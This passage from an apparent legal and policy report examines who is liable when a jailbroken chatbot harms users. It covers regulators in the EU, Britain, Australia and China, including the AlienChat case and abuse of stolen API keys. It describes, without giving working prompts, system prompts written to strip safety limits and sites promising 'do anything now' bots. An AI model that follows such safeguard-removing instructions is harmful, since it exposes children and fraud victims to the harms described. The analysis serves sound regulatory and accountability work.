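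Proving the defect is the hardest part. The directive doesn't treat information as a product, so the platform might argue that the girl's complaint is about the bot's words. She would answer that the defect was in the software, which continued a conversation about self-harm with a child for a month without showing her any crisis information. When judging safety, a court also has to consider how people can be expected to use the product. After several years of public jailbreaks, a platform would find it hard to argue that one was unforeseeable.

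The directive also makes it easier to get evidence. If the girl has a plausible case, a court can order the platform to disclose relevant evidence, which could include chat logs, safety tests and earlier complaints. If the platform refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if she shows that it is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

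#### Platform, developer or both

The platform is the most obvious defendant because it made the finished service. If a defect in the service and the hobbyist's actions together caused the harm, the platform, as the manufacturer, is liable for all of it. It can try to recover some of the money from the hobbyist later, but would probably recover nothing from an anonymous one. The platform's terms of service can't exclude or limit this liability, so a cap like Quora's, which is based on what the user paid, wouldn't work.

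The developer could be liable as the maker of a component, as in the American claims against Google, if a defect in the model made the platform's service defective too. The developer has a defence if the fault lay in how the platform designed the service or in the instructions the platform gave. For example, it would have a good defence if it offered a free self-harm filter and the platform turned it off. If both companies are liable, the girl can claim the full amount from either.

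Under a separate rule in the directive, an online marketplace that lets consumers buy from traders can be liable if it makes a product look like its own. That rule fits a shop selling other companies' apps better than a free bot from a hobbyist. The platform in this example could be liable without that rule, because it runs the bot itself.

A site that only hosts character cards is harder to sue. If the girl had downloaded the card from Chub AI and run it in SillyTavern with her own API key, no single company would have supplied the whole bot. The directive also exempts free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. She might still have a claim against the model's developer, but she would have to show that the model was defective on its own.

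### Britain regulates the bot's words as a user's

Britain's Online Safety Act puts its main duties on "user-to-user" services, where people can come across content from other users. Ofcom, the regulator, explained how this applies to chatbots in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (November 2024). It wrote the letter after an American teenager died and users of one chatbot platform made "virtual clones" of two dead British teenagers, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey.

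According to Ofcom, a site that lets people create chatbots and share them with others is a user-to-user service under Britain's Online Safety Act. The act treats any text, images or videos those bots produce as user-generated content and regulates them in the same way as a human's post.

That reading treats the reply as somebody else's information, which would help a platform under Section 230 in the United States but brings the reply under the act in Britain.

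The platform therefore has to assess the risk that users will encounter illegal or harmful content, take proportionate steps to reduce that risk and make reporting easy. Ofcom's letter describes measures from its draft codes of practice, including a named person responsible for compliance and a moderation team with enough staff and training to remove illegal posts swiftly. A site with no safety staff would struggle to show that it had taken these measures.

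The self-harm bot is more clearly covered in Britain than in much of the EU. Encouraging serious self-harm has been a specific offence since January 2024, and in January 2026 it became a priority offence, which platforms must take particular care to prevent. The offence depends on intent, which a chatbot doesn't legally have, so the act requires platforms to consider the state of mind of the person they can assume controls the bot. Here that is most naturally the hobbyist, whose instructions are strong evidence of what they intended.

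The girl's age gives the platform another reason to act. In Britain, services that children are likely to use must prevent them from seeing content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, even if it isn't illegal. A platform that allows such content for adults needs highly effective age checks. So the parents could expect the platform to keep an "ana buddy" away from a child without having to show that the bot was criminal.

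#### Chatbots outside the act

The act covers less when users don't share content. If the girl had written the bot's instructions herself and kept the bot private, no other user would have come across its replies, and the main duties might not apply. The same gap appeared during the dispute over Grok in early 2026. Ofcom opened an investigation into X, where people were posting the pictures, but said it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app in the same way, because the act doesn't cover every chatbot.

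Some services fall under other parts of the act. A chatbot that searches several websites is a search service. A service that generates pornography must check users' ages, but according to a note to Ofcom's letter, this rule covers only images, video and audio, so it doesn't apply to an erotic roleplay bot that only writes text. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation under the pornography rules into age checks at Novi, a company that runs a companion-bot service.

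In February 2026 the British government announced that it would extend the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots. It then used its Crime and Policing Bill to seek a power for ministers to do this through regulations. The change would mainly affect private bots and developers' own chatbots, because Ofcom already treats bots that users publish on Poe as covered. The rest of the act is still coming into force, and *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, gives mid-2027 as the expected date for full implementation.

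#### Who pays in Britain

Ofcom can fine a service up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In serious cases it can also ask a court to make payment companies stop dealing with the service, or make app stores and internet providers block access to it. Ofcom can't award the girl compensation, and the act doesn't give her a general right to sue for a breach.

In Britain, a girl harmed by a jailbroken bot would probably have to sue for negligence. British product liability law dates from 1987 and covers goods, and it is doubtful whether that includes software delivered online. Britain left the EU before the new product liability directive, so victims in most of the country are worse off than those in the EU. The position in Northern Ireland is more complicated. A girl in Belfast could have a quite different claim from one harmed by the same bot in Dublin, depending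 partly on how post-Brexit arrangements apply.

The US developer has few duties under the Online Safety Act when it only sells an API, because the platform provides the service that the girl used. The developer would have the same duties as the platform if it ran its own store of user-made bots, as OpenAI does with the GPT Store.

### Australia's separate rules for each layer

Australia's system comes closest to giving every company in the chain its own duties. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, the eSafety Commissioner enforces two groups of industry codes and standards. The first covers unlawful material, such as child sexual abuse material and pro-terror content. The second covers material that is legal for adults but unsuitable for children, including pornography and content that encourages self-harm.

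The standard on unlawful material distinguishes services that run a high-risk generative model from "model distribution platforms", which let people download models. A companion app has to address what its bots produce. A site that distributes open-weight models never sees the chats, so it mainly has to set rules for uploaders and act when uploaders break them.

Most of the age-restricted codes took effect on March 9, 2026. eSafety says they require companion chatbots either to stop generating sexually explicit and other age-inappropriate material or to use appropriate age checks. The chatbots must also provide crisis and mental health information. App stores had until September 9 to assess their risks, and their duties include age checks for apps rated 18+. For the self-harm bot, the platform would have to keep the material from the girl and point her to help, and the app store might have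 to stop her from downloading an adults-only app.

If a company disobeys a direction to comply, eSafety can ask the Federal Court for a penalty of up to A$49.5 million per breach.

The platform can't pass these duties to the company that made its model. eSafety says a service using an outside model still has "the ability, and responsibility" to filter users' prompts and check the model's outputs, even though it may not know what data the model was trained on.

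#### What the companion companies told eSafety

On October 16, 2025, eSafety sent legal notices to Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, asking how they protected children. The companies had to answer, but the expectations they had to report on are "non-binding", as the law firm Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026) points out. eSafety could use the notices to make Chub AI reveal that it wasn't checking its models' outputs, but not to make it start checking them.

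By its own answers, Chub had almost no protection against the bot in this example. Its terms of service didn't mention self-harm, and it didn't look for it in users' prompts or take any action on it. It didn't check any model's outputs for self-harm, pornography or child sexual exploitation, and relied instead on choosing models it believed were less likely to produce adult content. It used a list of banned words and phrases to catch new child exploitation material in prompts, but only on 56% of its models. It told eSafety that it had tested some models for weaknesses but had changed nothing as a result.

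| | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi | Chub AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent users to help when they mentioned self-harm | Yes | No | No | No |
| Checked prompts for self-harm | All models | Some models | Half its models | No models |
| Had a robust age check | No | No | No | No |
| Later change for Australian users | Age checks; no chat for under-18s | No free access | Promised more age checks | Blocked Australia |

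The table covers July to September 2025, except for the last row. The regulator didn't test the answers, and some are hard to interpret. For instance, Chai claimed that after a worrying message it switched to a model that gave "resources and de-escalation for self-harm", but eSafety found that it didn't direct users to support.

According to Chai's answers, it relied on an outside partner to host one of its models and provide the safety measures. The partner checked what users wrote but not what the model wrote back. If the girl had used that model, each company might have assumed that the other was responsible for catching a dangerous reply.

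eSafety's report says Chub blocked Australian users on October 1, about two weeks before the regulator sent its notices, so the notices don't seem to have caused the withdrawal. Earlier contact with the regulator, or the prospect of new codes, could still have influenced the company. Before the block, Australians who looked for some of Chub's characters got a message that the law restricted the content, and then the words "Please use a VPN". Blocking a country doesn't keep out users who already know how to hide their location.

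In an eSafety survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, 5% had used Character.AI at some point, compared with 0.4% for Chub. The regulator estimates that Australia has 2.5 million children in that age group, so this is about 125,000 and 10,000 children, though only about eight children in the survey had used Chub. Character.AI's changes probably protected more children than Chub's departure did, even though Chub had far weaker safeguards.

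#### A new right to sue

Australia's system will soon change under a law Parliament passed on November 25, 2026. The law creates a Digital Duty of Care, which requires online services to take appropriate action to keep users safe. It also lets people sue for damages and sets fines at A$109 million or up to 5% of global revenue, according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026).

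The right to sue starts 12 months after the law received royal assent, so it wouldn't help a girl the bot injured this month. Called It's *Australia chatbot liability* (2026), which relies on another outlet's reading of the bill, reports that, among other conditions, a claimant must show that the service failed in its duty and that this failure contributed substantially to the harm. One harmful conversation doesn't prove a failure by itself, but a month of them, with no crisis message and no working report button, would be much better evidence. A child could sue until at least her 21st birthday, and a court could also award damages for emotional distress.

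An Australian claimant has to show that the platform didn't do enough, even if the software worked as designed. The EU test is whether the product was defective, so a careful platform can still be liable. A platform that tests its bots and answers complaints but still misses a jailbroken one is therefore safer from a lawsuit in Australia than in the EU.

The law may also apply to the model's developer. The government planned for the duty to cover the whole "tech stack", including chatbots and companies that host other services' material, according to the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026). *Called It* describes a section on services that use AI to generate material over the internet, which could include an API. The developer would argue that it sold the API to a business and that the girl never used its service. Even if the duty applies,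 the appropriate action for a developer is likely to differ from that for a platform, which has the chat logs and the creator's account.

The government has promised to exempt low-risk small businesses, but the minister's examples were the websites of a café and a bookkeeper, as Jacqueline So (2026) reports in *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*. A small site full of uncensored characters is unlikely to qualify. Even a bot that has not been jailbroken could be covered, because the lower house extended the bill's definition of harm to children to include chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*.

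The industry codes and standards will remain in force until the new duty replaces them. Some other powers have already taken effect, including one that lets eSafety order the removal or blocking of nudify services.

### Who owes what for the self-harm bot

| | European Union | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Remove the bot once it knows it is illegal; protect minors, unless it is a small company; disclose that the bot is an AI | Assess risks; remove illegal content; keep self-harm content from children | Prevent the material or check ages; give crisis information; wider duty of care from late 2027 |
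| Model developer | Document the model; reduce systemic risks if it is among the most capable | Little, if it only sells an API | Possibly its own duty of care from late 2027 |
| Hobbyist | Probably nothing under the AI Act; national criminal law may apply | May have committed an offence | Codes aimed at services, not hobbyists; criminal law may apply |
| App store | Large stores must assess and reduce systemic risks | A court can order it to block the app | Assess risks; check ages for 18+ apps |
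| Whom the girl can sue | Platform, and perhaps the developer, over a defective product | Mainly the platform, for negligence | Negligence now; breach of the new duty from late 2027 |

The table does not show whether anyone could enforce these duties against a company with no staff or assets in the country. Ofcom fined the US-based message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for ignoring its requests for information. 4chan refused to pay and had already sued Ofcom in an American court. The DSA requires foreign services to appoint a legal representative in the EU, whom regulators can hold liable, but a site that ignores its other duties may not appoint one.

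The platform in this example would find it harder to ignore a foreign regulator, because it collects subscriptions from users in these countries and depends on an American developer that also does business in them. A regulator that can't collect a fine from the platform may still be able to ask the developer why it keeps supplying the model.

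## When does the person who wrote the instructions answer for them?

The hobbyist who wrote the self-harm bot had few duties under the rules for online services, but criminal law can apply directly to individuals. Chinese courts have already imprisoned people partly for the system prompts they wrote. Those people also ran the services their prompts controlled, so the cases don't settle what would happen to someone who only published a bot.

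### The AlienChat case

In 2023, two developers in Shanghai launched AlienChat, a companion app using foreign AI models. They marketed it to young people as a source of intimacy and emotional support. By April 2024 it had more than 116,000 users, 24,000 of them paying, and had collected 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000) in fees (Cao 2026, *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk*). That month, after users complained, police arrested the developers and the app stopped working.

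Investigators examined 12,495 chat segments from 150 randomly chosen paying users. They classed 3,618 segments, or 29%, as obscene. Of the 150 users, 141 had at least one obscene segment.

In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court convicted both developers of producing obscene material for profit. One received four years in prison and the other received eighteen months.

#### Why the court called them producers

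The court relied mainly on the system prompts. *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (Zhang, 2026) reports that these prompts allowed explicit sexual content and stated that the model need not be constrained by morality, ethics or law. The court treated this wording as evidence of intent. It also found that the developers had kept revising the prompts to make sexual conversations run more smoothly, and that the model would not have gone on producing obscene text without those revisions. In the court's view, the developers had trained a general model to write pornography and so had produced the obscene text.

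The court also cited China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, under which a provider bears a producer's responsibility for what its service generates. This argument is weaker because an administrative rule about who answers to a regulator doesn't necessarily settle who "produced" something under criminal law. The measures also took effect in August 2023, after AlienChat had launched. But the developers then ran the app for about eight more months without completing the security assessment or registration that the court said they needed.

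AlienChat's review process covered only the characters' backgrounds. Nobody substantively checked what users wrote or what the model replied. Reviewing the backgrounds couldn't have solved this problem, because the developers' own system prompt applied no matter which character the user chose.

#### Did the prompts cause the output?

On appeal, the defence argued that the prompts might not have caused the obscene replies. Zhou Xiaoyang, a lawyer for one of the developers, said his client had edited the prompt to make the bot more intelligent and emotionally responsive. He also said that the foreign models of the time were prone to explicit replies anyway and that users had steered the chats, according to the South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case*. He asked for expert witnesses and for experiments to test whether the same prompts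 would necessarily produce pornography.

"Necessarily" is too strict a test, since a model can answer the same message differently each time. A better experiment would be to send the same user messages to the same model many times, with and without the developers' prompt. Suppose 29% of the replies were obscene with the prompt. If 25% were obscene without it, the prompt made little difference. If only 3% were obscene without it, the prompt accounts for about nine tenths of the obscene replies.

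The defence's argument was plausible. When Rodriguez and colleagues compared custom GPTs with plain GPT-4, the two usually got the same verdict. By 2026, though, it may have been impossible to run the same comparison on the models AlienChat had used, because developers retire old versions.

The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court heard the appeal in January and May 2026 and ruled on December 3. It upheld both sentences but changed the offence to "producing and disseminating" obscene material for profit (刘, 2026, *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*, Beijing News). The first news reports don't include the court's reasoning, so it isn't clear how the judges answered the causal question.

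Officials had disagreed about the offence from the start. Police detained one developer for producing obscene material, prosecutors charged the same person with disseminating it, and the trial court changed the offence back to producing. That court had accepted that private, one-to-one chats lacked the usual features of dissemination. If the appeal judges decided that such chats count as dissemination, the ruling could affect platforms that never write a jailbreak, because a company can disseminate text without writing the prompt that produced it.

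### The Zhejiang convictions

In September 2026, Chinese media reported a second case, from the city of Yuyao in Zhejiang province. Zheng, a former AI programmer at a large games company, came across a foreign pornographic chatbot in 2024, then formed and led a team of six to build something similar. They jailbroke a model with rewritten system prompts and sold access to it through an overseas platform from January 2025. Users picked a character card, chatted and then spent points on pictures.

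The service generated over 370,000 still images and 6,000 animated ones, according to *训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) in 法治日报 (Legal Daily). Investigators checked 12,500 of the stills and all the animations, and classed more than 9,000 of the stills and 5,000 of the animations as obscene.

The defendants pointed out that users had chosen the characters and typed the commands. The court replied that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had substantial control over the output. It therefore found a direct causal link between the defendants' conduct and the obscene material. The court fined all six and sentenced them to prison terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months. None appealed, so no higher court has reviewed this reasoning.

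The team had taken in about $24,000, less than a twentieth of AlienChat's revenue. One of the judges, Zhu Zhanglin, said courts should also consider how widely material spreads and whether a service is open or closed. Zhu added that courts should discount raw totals somewhat, because AI makes it easy to generate many images.

Chinese regulators have other tools besides prosecution. In a recent campaign they removed more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026). Zhou argued that the authorities should have warned the start-up or ordered it to fix the app before prosecuting. That would have been reasonable if the company had overlooked a safeguard, but Zhou's argument is less persuasive when the company wrote instructions to remove one.

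China has since regulated companion services through measures on "human-like" AI interaction, which took effect on July 15, 2026 (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026, *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*). *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026), a social science journal article, argues that the measures don't make it clear enough whom they regulate and proposes separate duties for direct and indirect providers. A wrapper platform and the developer of its model would be obvious candidates for those two categories.

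### From app developers to bot creators

The AlienChat developers chose the models, wrote the prompts, collected the fees and could have filtered the chats. A bot creator on Poe usually only picks a model and writes a prompt. A court that cares most about who wrote the jailbreak would look at the creator, but the court in Yuyao cared about control over the output, and that approach would give a court more reason to look at the platform.

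AlienChat had authors in something like the creator's position. It promoted itself with a ranking of popular characters and rewards for authors, according to the Yangtse Evening Post (扬子晚报) article *国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判，法院改判两被告人犯制作、传播淫秽物品牟利罪，刑期未变* (2026). News reports mention no charges against those authors. Prosecutors may have thought them less blameworthy, or may have preferred to pursue two defendants they had already arrested rather than many people known only by screen names.

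In China, the charge also depends on whether the person sought to profit. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, identifies the AlienChat offence as Article 363 of China's Criminal Law, which requires a profit motive. Someone who publishes a free bot would more likely face Article 364, which covers dissemination without profit and carries a maximum of two years in prison. A creator who earns money from each message is closer to the AlienChat developers.

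Selling instructions can be enough for a conviction, even if someone else runs the model. *AI Systems Used for Large-Scale Production and Distribution of Obscene Content*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, records convictions in China of people who sold tools and tutorials for making pornography with AI. The entry is weak evidence because an AI system wrote the summary, but these convictions seem to be the nearest precedent for a creator who supplies only a jailbreak.

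### Is text-only role-play a crime in the United States or Britain?

The United States and Britain don't ban pornography in general, as China does, so a creator there who jailbreaks a model to write a romance between adults has probably broken a usage policy but not a criminal law. The jailbreak shows that the creator meant to defeat the model's safeguards, but prosecutors would need to look at what the bot was for to show that the creator intended to commit a crime.

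The hardest cases involve characters who are minors. Federal child pornography law in the United States covers images, so it doesn't apply to a bot that only writes text. Obscenity law can apply, because the Supreme Court held in 1973 that words alone can be obscene. A jury must decide whether the material appeals to a "prurient" (unhealthy or shameful) interest in sex, describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

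Prosecutions over text are rare, but they do happen. In 2021 a federal jury in Texas convicted Thomas Arthur, who ran a paid website of stories about the sexual abuse of children, and an appeals court later upheld most of the convictions. Other people had written many of the stories. A platform that charges for similar role-play therefore can't assume that hosting only fictional text makes it safe, and Section 230 wouldn't protect it from federal prosecution.

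In England and Wales, the offences covering indecent images of children don't extend to text either. But the Obscene Publications Act 1959 covers written material that tends to "deprave and corrupt" its likely readers. In 2012 the Court of Appeal held that describing child abuse to one person in a private internet chat could count as publication. A character card that contains such a scene could be obscene even before anyone chats with the bot. It is less clear who publishes the bot's replies, since the platform sends them and the creator never sees them.

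| What the bot does in text | United States | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Plays a romance between adults | Almost never prosecuted | Almost never prosecuted |
| Plays a sexualised child | May be obscene; prosecutions are rare | May be an obscene publication |
| Encourages suicide or self-harm | Depends on the state; free-speech law protects some encouragement | A crime if the creator intends to encourage it |
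| Writes phishing emails | A crime if the creator intends to help a fraud | A crime to make or supply a tool knowing it is designed for fraud |
| Writes malware | A crime if the creator intends to help a hacker | A crime to supply a tool believing it is likely to be used for hacking |

English law is stricter than American law with the creators of cybercrime bots because it punishes supplying the tool, whether or not anyone uses it. Its definition of a tool includes electronic data, so it could cover a system prompt. American prosecutors would more often have to connect the creator to a crime that somebody committed or planned. In either country, the creator's purpose would be fairly obvious if the bot were called "phishing assistant", but less clear if it were a general "do anything now" bot.

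### Stolen keys

A creator or user who runs a bot on a stolen API key is much easier to pursue, because the theft is unlawful whatever the bot writes. The key's owner is also billed for the usage and, under contracts like Anthropic's, may have to persuade the supplier to waive the charges.

In 2024 the security firm Permiso deliberately exposed one of its own Amazon cloud keys online and recorded how it was used. Over two days, strangers used it for more than 75,000 requests to AI models, mostly for sexual role-play. A single key can evidently support a whole service, so resellers like those Graphika found on 4chan can profit from a few keys.

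In December 2024, Microsoft sued members of one such network, which it calls Storm-2139, in a federal court in Virginia. It accused them of using stolen customer keys to reach its Azure OpenAI service, bypassing its safeguards and reselling access to people who made abusive images, including fake sexual images of celebrities. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer people to the police.

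Microsoft divided the network into creators, who built the tools, providers, who supplied them, and users, who made the images. It sued under laws on hacking, copyright and organised crime, among others, so it had a case even against people who never made an illegal image. It would have had far fewer options against a bot creator who used a paid account and broke only the usage policy.

### Screen names, borders and copied cards

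Microsoft's case also shows how much work it can take to identify people. Microsoft first sued ten unnamed defendants, and it had investigators and lawyers that most victims don't have. A platform may know only a creator's email and IP addresses, though one that pays its creators should also have their payment details. In the United States, a victim can ask a court to order the platform to reveal a creator's identity, but many courts first require evidence that the claim has some merit.

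Where the creator lives usually matters more than where the bot runs. Police in China could arrest the Yuyao team's members even though the team used an overseas platform. Extradition normally requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries, so an American who writes an explicit bot that is legal in the United States faces little risk from Chinese prosecutors as long as they stay out of China.

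Shared character cards make it harder to prove who did what. One person may write a harmless character, a second may add a jailbreak and upload the result under the first person's name, and a third may run it on a model that neither of the others had in mind. The name on the card is therefore poor evidence of who wrote the jailbreak. An earlier copy or the upload record would be more reliable.

Someone who reposts a card unchanged may never have read its instructions, which would make it hard to prove intent. Intent would be easier to prove if they added a note saying that the card still gets past a particular model's safeguards.

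Prosecuting creators one at a time also wouldn't reduce the supply much, since even the popular adult-tagged bots studied on FlowGPT came from 190 people. Prosecution makes more sense for the few who sell jailbreaks in bulk or build bots for serious crime. Publicity may deter some of the others. After the AlienChat arrests, some Chinese developers expanded their lists of blocked words and invited users to test their filters, according to the South China Morning Post.

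### The user who steers the bot

A user can also get a harmless bot to break the rules. If someone gets a recipe assistant to write a phishing email and sends it, the user has committed the fraud, and the assistant's creator has done nothing wrong. The creator would be more responsible if they learned that people were using the bot this way and then advertised it for that purpose.

Private users mostly go unpunished in the Chinese cases. The law can punish a commercial supplier without punishing the customer. For example, a bookshop can break the law by selling an obscene book that its customers may legally read at home. This weakens an objection from Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, who argued that AlienChat's developers had at most helped users to make pornography, and that it was questionable to punish the helpers when nobody had charged the users.

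Users in China have faced legal action for publishing or selling what they generate. A court sentenced one defendant to ten months in prison for using AI to write pornographic novels for profit (King of Computer Media, *China’s first case of using AI to write pornographic novels for profit*, 2025). Police in Jinhua, Zhejiang, detained eight people over AI-made pornography after a comics fan reported accounts offering "customized services" (Cao, *Calls grow to curb obscene content generated by AI*, 2026). In a civil case in March 2026, a Beijing court ordered a user to apologise and pay compensation for publishing defamatory AI-generated videos about a dead livestreamer.

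In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, a comparison of Chinese and American rules on companion bots, 辛 (2026) writes that American rules leave more to the user's choice than Chinese rules do and intervene mainly over dangers such as suicide. American criminal law also leaves some room for private use. The US Supreme Court held in 1969 that the government can't punish someone merely for having obscene material at home, though that protection doesn't extend to sending it over the internet.

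When both the creator and the user contributed to a harmful reply, the order of events matters. A user who asks a jailbroken hacking bot for malware shares the creator's purpose, but a teenager who mentions skipping dinner to a bot with hidden instructions to praise fasting does not. A court could see what the user asked for in the chat log, but it would also need the system prompt to see what the bot would have done without being asked.

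## Which layer should answer for which harm?

A court can often use the chat log and the system prompt to work out who contributed what to a harmful reply. It still has to decide who should pay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is uncertain whether existing liability law is adequate for AI harms, partly because model developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility for them. But legal scholars have argued about shared responsibility for decades, and their theories about accidents, corporate fraud and file sharing apply fairly well to jailbroken bots.

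### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply?

The idea of the least-cost avoider comes from the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi. Pardolesi and Tassone, in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, explain that he wanted accident law to reduce three kinds of cost. Primary costs are the injuries and the precautions against them. Secondary costs depend on how widely the law spreads a loss, since $100,000 can ruin one family but hardly matters to a million customers who pay ten cents each. Tertiary costs are the costs of running the legal system, such as courts and lawyers.

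Suppose a phishing bot will cause $10,000 in losses. The platform could find and delete it for $5, the model developer could block it for $200, and the likely victims would need $2,000 of training to protect themselves. If the platform has to pay for the losses, it will spend the $5. Making the developer pay for them instead would also stop the bot, but stopping it would cost $195 more.

In practice, nobody has such precise figures. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) proposes that when it isn't clear who could avoid a harm most cheaply, the cost should fall on whoever can most easily correct a wrong choice of liable party by getting the right one to act. A developer that had to pay for phishing losses could charge careless platforms more or require them to test their bots, while a phishing victim can't bargain with anybody. This argument favours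 making one of the companies liable, but it is weaker for an own-key platform, which may have no contract with the developer.

The least-cost avoider test is also most useful when one party's precautions make everyone else's unnecessary, which is rarely true here. A platform can delete a jailbroken bot, but when a user types a jailbreak into a harmless bot, only the model's safeguards or a filter on the chat will help.

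Calabresi and Melamed add that a society may choose a rule for its effect on who ends up richer or poorer, as well as for its efficiency. Few people would call it fair to leave the loss with an injured teenager, even though doing so would save a lot in legal fees.

### When should a bystander have to step in?

Platforms and developers usually don't write the jailbreak, so making them pay needs a further justification. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, examined a similar problem with lawyers and accountants whose clients commit fraud. He defined gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who could disrupt someone else's misconduct by refusing to cooperate. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applies the idea to the internet and quotes Kraakman's four conditions, which are roughly these:

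1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties can't deter the wrongdoers.
2. Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent it.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoers have.
4. Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also considered the costs to innocent third parties. A bot that writes malware is serious enough to meet these conditions, but a mild romance that breaks a usage policy is not. Testing bots is inexpensive, but platforms often have too little reason to act because popular bots bring in users. The main difficulty is that platforms can't reliably prevent the harm, since a creator removed from one can move to another or run an open-weight model.

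Kraakman distinguished several roles for gatekeepers. A whistleblower reports misconduct to the authorities, a bouncer turns people away on simple grounds, and a chaperone closely supervises a client over a continuing relationship. App stores and card processors make reasonable bouncers, since they can refuse a platform that has no complaints system. The platform is the natural chaperone because it has the bot's instructions and history. A model developer can turn away a customer or warn it about a suspicious bot, but would find it much harder to supervise every character on Poe.

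*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) lists well-known weaknesses of the approach. Gatekeepers may put more effort into escaping liability than into preventing wrongdoing, and they depend financially on the clients they are supposed to monitor. Using several gatekeepers can also leave gaps between them. The companion app Chai had such a gap when its outside partner checked what users wrote but not what the model replied.

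### What if everybody did a small part?

Philosophers and computer scientists call this the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible for it. Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computer systems in 1996 and, with co-authors, to machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022).

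Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that software used to come mostly from a team inside one organisation, but an AI product now often depends on several organisations, each of which controls its own part. They use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company can't see what others in the chain are doing. Companies generally know their direct partners, and perhaps their partners' partners, but often nobody further away.

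A risk assessment requires knowing both how a model was trained and how it is being used, and Cobbe and colleagues doubt that any one company will usually know both. On JanitorAI, for example, a model developer may know only that requests come through OpenRouter, and JanitorAI has little idea how the developer trained the model.

The paper suggests that model providers could learn more through "know your customer" checks, like those banks carry out, and by monitoring for misuse, though it warns that monitoring would reveal only one or two steps of the chain. It also accuses providers of using standard contracts to keep control of their technology while disclaiming responsibility for what happens with it. It rejects the idea that everybody in the chain is equally responsible, but doesn't propose a formula for dividing responsibility.

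A reviewer on the legal website Jotwell notes that others have used the many-hands problem to argue for strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault. This would help a victim who can't discover which company was careless, but a careful company may end up paying as much as a careless one.

*Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) addresses the narrower question of how a site like Hugging Face, where people share AI models, should decide what to remove. Gorwa and Veale excluded the GPT Store because its users couldn't upload models, but bots raise much the same difficulty. A moderator can read the text a bot contains, but the bot can also produce much more.

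They describe three standards a site could use to judge a model, based on its intended use, misuse that has already happened, or its likely uses. These resemble liability based on intent, liability based on knowledge and strict liability. A bot called "phishing assistant" fails on intended use alone. A general "do anything now" bot might stay up until the platform learns that someone has used it for fraud. Judging bots by their potential uses would be far too strict, since Ogundoyin and colleagues got more than nine in ten ordinary custom GPTs to write a phishing email.

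Even a clear case can be hard to handle. In 2022 a YouTuber trained a model on posts from 4chan's politics board, used it to publish more than 30,000 posts there, and then uploaded it to Hugging Face as "GPT-4chan". Hugging Face's chief executive first suggested keeping the model online with more warnings and without the button that let casual visitors try it. Staff later blocked it completely because they couldn't find a way to restrict it to researchers.

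### The developer, the platform or the creator?

The best-known supporters of holding developers responsible are US senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary argues that holding AI companies accountable for their choices gives them a reason to build safer systems. This argument is strong for frontier models, because a safer model protects people on every platform that uses it, including platforms with no safety staff. The large differences between models in the audit by Steel and colleagues also suggest that the developer's choices matter. A large developer can also afford to compensate victims and spread the cost across its customers.

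Trial lawyers and victims' lawyers back the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. They know how hard it is for victims to get compensation, but they would also bring many of the new lawsuits.

The best argument against holding the developer responsible is that someone deliberately defeated its safeguards. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that when a customer strips the safeguards from a model used through an API, the developer's liability should fall and the deployer's or user's should rise. A jailbreak gets around safeguards without removing them, so this argument doesn't apply exactly. The developer also still deserves some blame if the safeguards were very easy to beat. *Operational Agency* (2026), which focuses mostly on copyright, argues that a malicious prompt may break the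 chain of responsibility, but that a developer that carelessly made a tool "so easily exploited" may still be partly liable.

The AI LEAD Act could also weaken the platform's incentives. A deployer sued for misuse or an unauthorised modification could ask a court to dismiss the claim if the developer is available and solvent, according to the National Law Review. For a platform running bots on Claude or GPT, the developer would nearly always be solvent. But the bill defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a covered product, so victims could argue that a platform is the developer of its chat app, even though it bought the model from somebody else.

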